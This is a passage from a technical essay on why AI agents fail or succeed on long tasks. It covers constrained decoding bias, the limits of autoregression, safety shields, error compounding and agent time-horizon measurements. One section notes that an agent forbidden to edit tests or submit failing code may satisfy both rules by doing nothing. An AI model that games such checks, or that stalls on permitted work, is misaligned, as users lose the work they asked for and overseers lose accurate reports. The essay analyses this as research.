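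Many tasks also become easy when the agent doesn't need the best solution. Finding a shortest plan in Blocks World is NP-hard, but an agent that follows the two block-stacking rules always builds the tower. It moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan has to move that block at least once, so the agent never takes more than twice the minimum number of moves. A user who wants working software or a correct report usually doesn't mind if the agent took a few unnecessary steps.

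It is harder to say how many practical tasks are like this. Planning researchers wrote Hoffmann's domains and the competition problems to test planners, so they are not a random sample. They also have exact rules and complete information. Bonet and Geffner say that it is not yet clear how to extend planning width to actions with uncertain outcomes, which an agent on a real computer faces all the time.

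### The features that matter

Reversibility helps most when every action that could do harm can be undone. Hoffmann proves that a solvable task has no dead ends if each action meets one of two conditions. Either another action can restore everything it removed without destroying anything else that was there before, or its results are permanent and it removes nothing that the goal or any other action needs. Inflating a flat tyre meets the second condition because neither the goal nor any other action needs the tyre to be flat. From any state, the agent can undo the reversible steps and then follow a plan from the start, skipping the permanent steps it has already taken. A coding agent with version control can similarly undo its file edits, but not an email it has sent.

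If a task has dead ends, much depends on whether the agent can recognise them. In Hoffmann's Mystery domain, trucks use fuel that can't be replaced. A truck may spend the last unit on the wrong trip, and the score can still indicate a route to the goal because it ignores fuel consumption. Even accurate information about the danger is useless after the trip, so the agent has to notice it beforehand and refuse to go.

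Subgoals can also interact without any obvious connection. Two deliveries by the Mystery trucks may involve different parcels and destinations but compete for the same fuel. Money, time and disk space can link the parts of an agent's task in the same way. If the parts share no scarce resource and none undoes another, as with the parcels on the grid, the agent can finish them one by one in any order.

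The remaining feature is how early the agent can measure progress. When an agent colours a map with three colours, the number of coloured regions rises with every step, even after a mistake that rules out a complete colouring. A better measure would drop, or stop rising, as soon as the agent made that mistake.

Bonet and Geffner describe a condition that at least prevents an agent from going in circles. In every possible loop through the rules, some count must fall at least once and never rise. The grid agent's distance from the nearest parcel rises again after a delivery, but each delivery lowers the number of undelivered parcels, and no rule raises that number. An agent has no such guarantee if repairing one fault may introduce another.

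## Filtering the next token or the next action

A program that reads a language model's output often needs it in an exact format, such as a database query. Grammar-constrained decoding guarantees the format by filtering tokens. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. A parser, a program that contains the rules of the format, identifies the tokens after which the text could no longer become valid. The harness removes those tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and uses them to pick the next token at random.

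An exact parser removes every dead end, so the model can always complete the text in the right format. Few checks on an agent's actions are this reliable. Any problems that remain with an exact parser come from filtering itself, not from a badly written rule.

### Possible and probable continuations

Suppose a model starts its output with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, while all of those after B are.

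| First token | Model's probability | Valid continuations | Probability of this start and a valid output | Share of all valid outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 | 8% |
| B | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | 92% |

A valid output can start with either token, so the filter keeps both, and the filtered model still starts with A 90% of the time. Rejection sampling lets the model write freely and then discards the invalid outputs. This gives the right proportions, with only 0.009/0.109, or about 8%, of the remaining outputs starting with A. But it discards 89% of the outputs here, and it can discard nearly all of them when the text is long and the format is strict.

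The filter goes wrong because it treats a 1% chance of a valid ending and a 100% chance as the same. Let c(x) be the probability that the model, writing freely from the partial text x, produces a valid output. By Bayes' rule, the model should choose the next token v with probability

P(v | x) × c(xv) / c(x)

where xv is the text with v added. For A this gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.109, the 8% in the table. The filter uses 1 in place of c(xv) whenever a valid ending is possible and 0 when it isn't.

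*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls c the survival probability. c is also a value function, with the partial text as the state, the unfiltered model as the policy, and a reward of 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one. So c(x) is the average of c(xv) over the possible next tokens v, weighted by their probabilities. This is Bellman's equation for a fixed policy, which averages over actions, whereas the earlier version took the best action.

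Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, measured the distortion in a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string ending in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did end in 1. When they filtered its tokens with a grammar that allows only 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings starting with 1, that fell to 30%. The model often began with 0, after which the filter allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the same 17 strings with a model that gives them all equal probability. The string 00000 should appear once in 17 outputs, but with the filter it appears half the time.

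### Estimating the missing value

Park and colleagues' correction, ASAp, learns c from the model's outputs. It starts with the filter's assumption that c is 1 for every permitted partial text. After each output, it works back from the end and lowers its estimates to account for the tokens that the parser removed. Once it has produced 00000, it estimates that a first digit of 0 almost never leads to a valid output, so it rarely starts that way again. The estimates never fall below the true values and converge to them as the number of outputs grows.

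The researchers tested ASAp with Mistral-7B on 36 problems, drawing 2,000 outputs for each. It came much closer than the filter to the right proportions on two kinds of programming problem, but not on six sentence-parsing problems. In some cases it had hardly improved after 2,000 attempts. ASAp produced correct programs 38% more often than the filter on problems with bit operations, but 73% less often on problems with text strings. On one problem ASAp was right 1,588 times and the filter 12, while on another ASAp was right 69 times and the filter 363.

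These mixed results aren't surprising, because c measures the chance that an output is valid, not that it is correct. Correcting for c restores the model's relative probabilities for valid programs, which may favour bad ones. An agent that needs a correct program needs the value function for correctness, which a grammar doesn't contain.

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) added information of this kind in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their harness generates ten outputs in parallel. Each time it extends an output, it multiplies that output's weight by the share of probability the filter kept. When the weights become too uneven, it drops low-weight outputs and copies high-weight ones.

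In the example with A and B, nine of the ten outputs start with A on average. If the invalid continuations after A go wrong at the very next token, the filter removes 99% of the probability there, so each A output gets a weight of 0.01 and the B output keeps a weight of 1. B then has 1/1.09 of the total weight, which is the correct 92%. However, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten outputs starts with B, and reweighting cannot add one. If the fault appears only after a hundred tokens, the weights stay equal until then.

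The harness can also adjust the weights using checks that are too slow to run on every possible token. For data-science code, it runs the unfinished program on a test case and looks for errors. For goal inference, where the model writes the goal of a block-stacking problem in a formal language, it simulates a known plan and compares the result with the goal written so far. The scores below are out of 100, and those for molecules measure how closely a molecule resembles a drug.

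| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data-science code | Database queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 6.3 | 13.2 | 21.3 | 53.1 |
| Grammar filter | 8.6 | 18.9 | not used | 55.9 |
| Filter and weights | 8.3 | 22.8 | not used | 59.7 |
| Filter, weights, copying and task checks | 41.9 | 57.7 | 40.7 | 62.0 |

Correcting the filter's bias added less than four points wherever it helped. Most of the improvement on the first three tasks came after the harness also had the task checks and could copy promising outputs. Loula and colleagues suggest that the bias may be mild in these tasks. The result gives agent designers a reason to work on checks that detect more than bad formatting. Running the checks early also saved work. In three of the four tasks, the full method matched or beat a version that weighted only finished outputs, even when that version had ten times as many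 outputs.

*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method starts from complete outputs and revises them repeatedly, as *TreeCoder* (2025) explains. All three corrections converge to the right proportions with enough computing time.

The bias can be much larger in other formats. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured it on a scale from 0 (the filtered and correct distributions are identical) to 1 (they don't overlap). For small JSON formats, the gap ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 with Qwen3-8B. For nested brackets, one comparison began with a gap of 0.418. Looking one token further ahead reduced it only to 0.359, while calculating c exactly reduced it to 0.014. A separate measurement on the same bracket grammar gave 0.996, so the figure depends heavily on the set-up. For some JSON formats,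 one-token lookahead increased the gap.

The exact calculation was possible because these formats are small or have a simple structure. Nie and colleagues prove that calculating c for a context-free grammar (the usual kind for programming languages) is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that the calculation can be this hard even for a rule as simple as a required ending. It becomes manageable if each token depends only on the one before it, but language models use far more context.

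Training can also give the model some of the foresight that the filter lacks. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes how to train a model by reinforcement learning while the filter is on, so that the model adapts to the restrictions. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this improved filtered output by 9.8 points on average without extra computation at run time. On two of the tasks, it did at least as well as weighting methods that generated ten times as much text.

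### Texts that are hard to write from left to right

Even without a filter, some texts are hard to write one token at a time. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives the example of a large number followed by its two prime factors. A program can produce such texts quickly by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A model that writes the number first must then factor it, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for large numbers. If no efficient way exists, any ordinary language model's output will differ almost completely from the program's once the numbers are long enough.

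*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result about texts that consist of a logical formula with true-or-false variables, followed by values that make the formula true. Checking a finished text is easy, but to write the first value, the model has to determine whether any solution begins with it.

The proof relies on the fact that deciding whether a formula has a solution is NP-complete. Take any formula F, add a new variable x, and form the statement "x is false or F is true". This always has a solution, because x can be false, but it has a solution with x true exactly when F has a solution. If a model gave a positive probability to exactly the correct texts, anyone could find out whether F has a solution by checking whether the model gives "x is true" a probability above zero.

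Like the previous section's argument about step rules, Lin and colleagues' argument relies on an NP-complete problem, but it lets the model's parameters come from unlimited training or even an infallible source, as long as their number grows only polynomially with the length of the text. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no such model can solve the problem if it computes each token in polynomial time. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) applies similar reasoning to filters. If P ≠ NP, there are efficient models and easily checked rules for which no efficient left-to-right model can produce exactly the outputs that pass the filter.

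These are worst-case results about getting every text right, and a model could still solve most of the formulas that people care about. Lin and colleagues also describe how a model can avoid the limit by writing hidden symbols before the visible text. For example, it could choose a solution first and then write a formula to fit it. Hidden symbols after the visible text add no such power, so working helps only if it comes before the answer. But a model that receives a formula from a user can't choose the solution first, and may need an impractical amount of computation to find one.

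### A shortcut that hides the need to plan

A model can also fail to learn a next step that is easy to compute. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, using the kind of star-shaped graph that Xu and colleagues later used. The model has to write out the whole path from the centre to a given endpoint. The path is easy to find by working backwards from the endpoint, because each node has only one node before it.

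The trouble comes from teacher forcing, the standard way of training a model to predict text. While the model learns to predict each node, its input contains the correct earlier nodes. To predict the third node, the model can therefore find the second in the list of connections and copy the node it leads to, without using the endpoint. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer.

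The shortcut doesn't work for the first node after the centre, where several paths begin. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it already predicts the later nodes correctly, so they no longer provide a useful training signal. It has to learn the whole backward search from the signal at the first node alone, and a search with a single wrong step gives an answer no better than a guess. If the search takes five steps and each step has three candidate operations, only one of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations works, and getting some of the steps right doesn't help the model find it.

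The researchers trained several models, including GPT-2 Large, on up to 200,000 graphs until the models made no errors on the training data. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as random guessing would, or half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, the models almost always followed its path to the end, as expected if they were using the shortcut.

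Filtering out moves that don't follow a real connection wouldn't solve this, because every move along a wrong path follows one. The filter would allow the whole route to the wrong endpoint. To reject the wrong first node, it would have to trace the paths itself.

Changing the training helps. Even small models trained from scratch could solve the task when they learned to write the path backwards from the endpoint. Hiding the earlier correct nodes during training removes the shortcut, but this worked only on some of the easier graphs. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes that remedy as inconsistent. Xu and colleagues later trained models to write out the path, and these also succeeded. A model that chooses one token at a time can therefore solve the task if its training doesn't reward skipping the search.

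### Safety, liveness and shields

An agent's rules usually apply to actions, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. What a filter can do with these rules depends on the difference between safety and liveness. A safety property holds if something bad never happens, such as the agent deleting customer data. Any run that violates the property does so at a particular step, and no later action can undo the violation, so a filter can enforce the property by refusing that step.

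A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent finishes moving the data to a new server. No single step violates the property as long as the agent can still finish, however much time it has wasted. A filter that blocks every step leading to a dead end therefore keeps the goal reachable, but the agent may still never reach it.

A deadline turns the goal into a safety property. If the agent has to finish within 500 steps, a filter can block any action that would leave too few steps to reach the goal. But identifying those actions requires the shortest distance to the goal from each state. That distance is a value function, and computing it requires lookahead.

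A filter can also block every route to the goal. Suppose a coding agent may not submit code that fails a test and may not edit the tests. Both rules are sensible, but if one test contains a mistake, the agent may have no permitted way to finish. It should then stop and ask for help, but neither rule requires this. An agent that does nothing obeys both rules, so an evaluation of such rules must report how many tasks the agent completes as well as how many violations the rules prevent.

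*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses filters to keep an agent safe while it learns by trial and error. The designer writes a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen, and a program converts the rule into a "shield". The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision or replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. The agent's direction still comes from its reward, and the shield only limits how the agent may pursue it.

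Refusing actions with immediate bad effects is not enough, because an earlier action may already have made the bad outcome unavoidable. The standard way to compute a shield therefore works backwards from the bad outcomes, before the agent starts:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until there are no new states to mark.
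4. Allow only actions that can't lead to a marked state.

A robot moves along a corridor with a charger at one end. Its battery holds ten units and loses one each time step, whether the robot moves one place or stands still, and it must never run out away from the charger. To build the shield, the designer first marks every state with an empty battery away from the charger, then states with one unit left at a distance of two or more, then states with two units left at a distance of three or more, and so on. At the end, the marked states are exactly those in which the battery has fewer units than the distance back to the charger. The finished shield needs only to compare these two numbers, but the designer had to look ahead to find that rule.

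If a parcel is five places from the charger, the robot can fetch it and return with no charge left. If the parcel is six places away, the shield makes the robot turn back at the fifth place every time. The robot would need a bigger battery or a second charger to fetch it, but the shield does not report this. Even when the parcel is close enough, the shield allows the robot to stay at the charger forever.

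To compute a shield, the designer needs a model of what each action might do in every state. Such a model is easy to build for a corridor but much harder for a computer connected to the internet, so a rule for a language model agent will often have to be based on a command's immediate effect. The rule can block a command that deletes a database but may allow one that turns off the backups a week before the disk fails.

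## Whether errors grow or are corrected over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. A filter that blocks illegal steps does little to change this, because a legal step can still be wrong. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has used this arithmetic to argue that language models are a dead end for long tasks.

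### Success as a power of step accuracy

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the best-known version of the error-compounding argument to a paper that LeCun published in 2022. If every token has a probability e of being wrong, an output of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, however small e is. LeCun concludes that models shouldn't generate text token by token. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that he presented his own architecture as a better alternative at a New York University seminar.

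The formula needs three assumptions. The error rate stays the same throughout, errors are independent of one another, and no error is ever repaired. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the same assumptions and work out how long a task can be. If p is the probability of getting a step right, the success rate after H steps is pᴴ. Setting this equal to a target rate s and taking logarithms gives

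H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from this. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times longer, even though it looks like a tiny improvement on a single-step test. Feasible task length can therefore keep doubling while gains in step accuracy shrink.

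### Mistakes that can be repaired

According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself as it goes along. The assumption that a model doesn't correct its errors matters even more for agents. For example, a coding agent that misspells a variable name gets an error message and fixes it, so the misspelling has no effect on the finished program.

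Miranda proposes a rival model with two states, on course and off course. Suppose an agent on course has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, and an agent off course has a 10% chance of getting back. In the long run the agent is on course 10/11 of the time, or about 91%, however long the task is. If it could never get back, its chance of still being on course after 900 steps would be about 0.01%.

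LeCun's formula still applies to errors that the agent can't undo. If the agent errs on 1% of steps and one error in a hundred can't be undone, it has a 0.01% chance of making such an error at each step, and its chance of avoiding them all falls to half after about 6,900 steps. If every error can be undone, that chance doesn't fall. We can therefore predict little about a long run from the per-step error rate unless we also know what fraction of errors can't be undone.

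Miranda suggests fitting both models, with and without repair, to the success rates of systems that work with a verifier, such as the program that checks proofs in the formal language Lean. If the model with repair fits better, the relevant comparison is between language models with and without a verifier, and there is no need to abandon token-by-token generation. Miranda reports no results from this experiment.

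### The bounds from imitation learning

In imitation learning, errors can grow because the imitator learns only from an expert's actions in the situations the expert faced. After a mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never faced, where it has no example to follow. Language models have a similar problem because they first learn from text that people wrote and then have to continue their own.

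Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose the imitator errs with probability ε in the expert's situations, and each bad step costs at most 1. The first mistake happens at any given step with probability at most ε, and in the worst case it spoils all the remaining steps. Over T steps the expected loss is then at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

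which is within their bound of εT². With ε at 0.1%, the agent may lose about 5 steps out of 100, but about 20 out of 200. Doubling the length quadruples the loss.

The loss grows much more slowly if the imitator can recover from its mistakes. If each mistake loses at most u steps, the total loss is about uεT, or one step out of 200 when u is 5. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed DAgger in 2011 to teach recovery. The imitator acts, the expert labels each situation the imitator reaches with the right action, and the imitator trains on those examples as well.

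Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra revised the pessimistic bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They studied plain imitation with the logarithmic loss, the usual training objective for language models. If the expert is deterministic and the total reward for a run is at most R, the shortfall is of the order

R × log|Π| / n

where n is the number of complete demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the imitator could have learned. The length of the task doesn't appear. The older analysis takes ε as given, whereas here a longer demonstration also contains more steps to learn from, so ε falls as the task gets longer.

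This works only if the imitator uses the same parameters at every step, so that it has no more to learn on a long task than on a short one. The expert's policy also has to be among those the imitator could learn. The demonstrations have to be complete runs of the same task, and few companies have thousands of records of someone building their product from start to finish. Still, length alone doesn't force an imitator's errors to grow quadratically.

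### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested how language models behave when they have nothing to plan. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan is a sequence of these words, given to the model one per turn, and the model looks up each word's number and adds it to a running total.

In the main experiment, the models had to answer without written reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its error rate were constant, its accuracy would be about 95% per turn, well below its accuracy at the start. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the smaller ones could already do each step.

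The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding two of them when each was the only task. They did worse when they also had to carry a total from turn to turn, and worst when they had to look things up as well. They therefore seem to struggle to keep track of the state while doing something else.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right. Some models did worse than at the start even when the whole history was correct, which is an effect of the longer context. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which they call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way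 will continue a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

Larger models did better when the history was correct, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. But even these models deteriorated when the history contained errors. LeCun's formula is too optimistic for such models, because each error makes the next more likely.

Qwen3 models that think before answering did not show self-conditioning, the tendency to make more mistakes when the context contains earlier ones. They were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of only correct ones. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern. Another possible reason is that the harness deleted their earlier thinking, so their reasoning started fresh each turn. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by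 step did not remove self-conditioning, and neither did telling it to recheck its work. The checks filled up the context, and the models made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

A simpler remedy was to show the model only its most recent turns. This worked well, but the history of a running sum is unusually easy to shorten, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. An agent looking for a bug also needs to know which fixes have already failed.

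Thinking also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, even models as large as DeepSeek-V3 could add at most about six numbers at once. With it, GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5 never corrected itself, it must have made fewer than one mistake in 9,700 additions.

It is less clear whether self-conditioning is common in practical tasks. The researchers read annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that something similar had happened in about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld, 33% on WebShop (an online shopping simulation) and 20% on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants). They admit that these judgements are subjective. An agent may repeat a failed search because its own record influenced it, or because it could not generate an alternative.

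### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The running-sum experiment was partly a response to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the models usually solved the Towers of Hanoi with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero beyond that. Giving the models the algorithm hardly helped. The Apple researchers took such collapses as a sign of fundamental limits to the models' reasoning.

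Sinha and colleagues reply that the models evidently knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed to execute it to the end. This is plausible because a small, steady error rate would produce a sudden collapse on this puzzle. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. With 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and 0.003% with ten.

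But a steady error rate can't explain the results on all the puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the Apple team tested, made around 100 correct moves in a large Hanoi puzzle. In a river-crossing puzzle, where people must cross in a small boat without forming forbidden groups, it went wrong after about four moves, though the solution took only 11. The kind of step mattered much more than the number of steps. River crossing also requires the player to bring people back from the far bank, so an obvious score for each step is misleading, as in the Sussman anomaly.

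Alex Lawsen pointed out two flaws in the test, in a reply that lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as first author. The larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and writing out a long Hanoi solution could exceed a model's output limit. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then eased the output limit by having models solve the Hanoi puzzle a few moves at a time. The models still had trouble at around eight disks, so the output limit can explain only part of the failures.

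### A million moves by majority

Solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of making them all correctly is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵. Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, made every move correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is not trained to reason at length.

MAKER uses a new call for every vote on every move. Each call receives the rules, the alternating Hanoi strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier moves. It returns the next move and the resulting position. An answer can be at most 750 tokens long and needs a lead of three votes to win.

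The success rate of a vote follows from a symmetry. Suppose each call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. This holds for every such pair, so the right answer wins with probability

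pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For n moves, the probability that every vote is right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ⁿ

If a model picks the correct move with probability p = 0.999, requiring a lead of two votes before accepting a move gives a 35% chance of finishing the million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of three raises that chance to about 99.9%. Less accurate models can also finish without an error, but they need more votes per move.

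| Accuracy of one call | Lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect run | Average calls per move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

The required lead in votes grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. A local check can therefore keep errors from compounding over almost any number of moves, provided the right answer is the most likely one at every step. On a move where the model is right only 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that chance further. One such move in a million is enough to ruin the run, even if average accuracy is very high.

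Meyerson and colleagues found some signs of correlated errors. In a preliminary test on 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both of two runs, which suggests that errors were mostly independent. But in the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting because the model kept misidentifying the top disk on a peg. The first two votes were also both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, especially when the harness repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Badly formatted or rambling answers were a sign that the model had become confused, so discarding them removed some errors that voting couldn't.

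Meyerson and colleagues also tested a more general version on multiplication, without giving it a strategy to carry out. Some model calls proposed ways to split the problem, and others voted on the proposals. In their tests, it multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and reached about 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers. But the models' training data contains many explanations of how to break up a multiplication, so we can't conclude that they would find a good way to break up an unfamiliar project.

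### Why voting barely helped with the running sum

Sinha and colleagues also had Gemma3 12B answer each turn several times without reasoning and took the majority answer. The repeated answers used as many tokens in total as one answer with written reasoning. Voting lengthened the runs only slightly, much less than reasoning did.

The most likely explanation is that their votes shared the same mistakes. Every sample at a given turn had the same long history in its context, including any earlier errors, whereas each MAKER call began with a short, clean prompt. Shortening the history improved accuracy, which supports this explanation.

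In MAKER, the model could also write out its working. GPT-4.1-mini isn't a reasoning model, but it typically used a few hundred tokens to list the top disks and rule out illegal moves, while Gemma had to give the new total immediately. If a model can't do a calculation in one pass, asking it again doesn't help. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes.

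Most agents can't copy MAKER's voting scheme directly. A Hanoi move has one right answer, so identical votes are easy to count, but a software bug may have several correct fixes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide which answers are equivalent, but that model's errors would then have to be independent too.

### Testing a constant failure rate

The work on MAKER and the running sum measures task length in steps, whereas METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures it in the time a human needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation runs each agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human needs, and reads the agent's time horizons off that curve.

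In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether a constant failure rate could explain these results. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, its success rate on a task of length t is

2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is its 50% horizon. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It fixes the other horizons too, since the 80% horizon must be log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, as in the first table of this section. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would reach 99% only on tasks of 14 minutes or less. Ord found that the model matched METR's early data reasonably well, and he presented it as a simple hypothesis to test further.

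Later figures fit a constant failure rate less well. METR puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would then be more than five hours, but METR puts it at 3 hours 6 minutes.

METR's description of GPT-5 gives a stronger reason for doubt. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had the same failure rate on all tasks, it would have got the same result in all six runs on only 3 to 7% of these tasks.

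Whether an agent succeeds therefore depends mostly on the task, not on chance mistakes. Some tasks contain something the agent can't do, and on others it can handle or correct whatever goes wrong. A mixture of easy and hard tasks also explains the low ratio for Mythos Preview. As tasks get longer, the agent fails the hard ones first, and success on the rest falls more slowly than it would if all tasks had the same failure rate. Voting could help on the one-third of tasks where an agent's results vary, but not on those where every attempt fails.

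Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the failure rate were constant over human time, an agent with a 30-minute horizon should succeed on 95% of 2-minute tasks and 50% of 30-minute ones, but difficulty rose too little over that range to produce such a large difference.

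In OpenAI's data, too, success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving about 21% for the longer tasks. In March the agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with a predicted 5%. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and its researchers may give agents different kinds of work when tasks are longer.

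### What the horizon figures can support

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Agents in these tests can run their code and see what went wrong, so a longer horizon may come from making fewer errors or from repairing more of them, and the horizon alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

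METR stresses that its time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can keep working, and that agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. A thousand-hour task is also different from a thousand one-hour problems. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. MAKER's fresh calls would be poorly suited to that because they don't include the history of earlier steps.

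The most recent figures are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Although METR (2026) had already introduced a larger set of tasks, the model solved some of the hardest ones, so few remained that could set an upper limit. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, discussed again with the software projects, raise further problems. The 80% horizon of about three hours is more reliable because the tasks cover that range.

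METR returned to the problem in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

METR expects agents to have longer time horizons on its tasks than on ordinary work, since its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is large and growing. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, which would put their 50% horizon at roughly two to three hours in October 2026. Five months earlier, METR had put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. The OpenAI agents' success rate also varied widely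 with the kind of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run to 35% on launching one and 25% on writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

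## Agents that write plans compared with agents that do not

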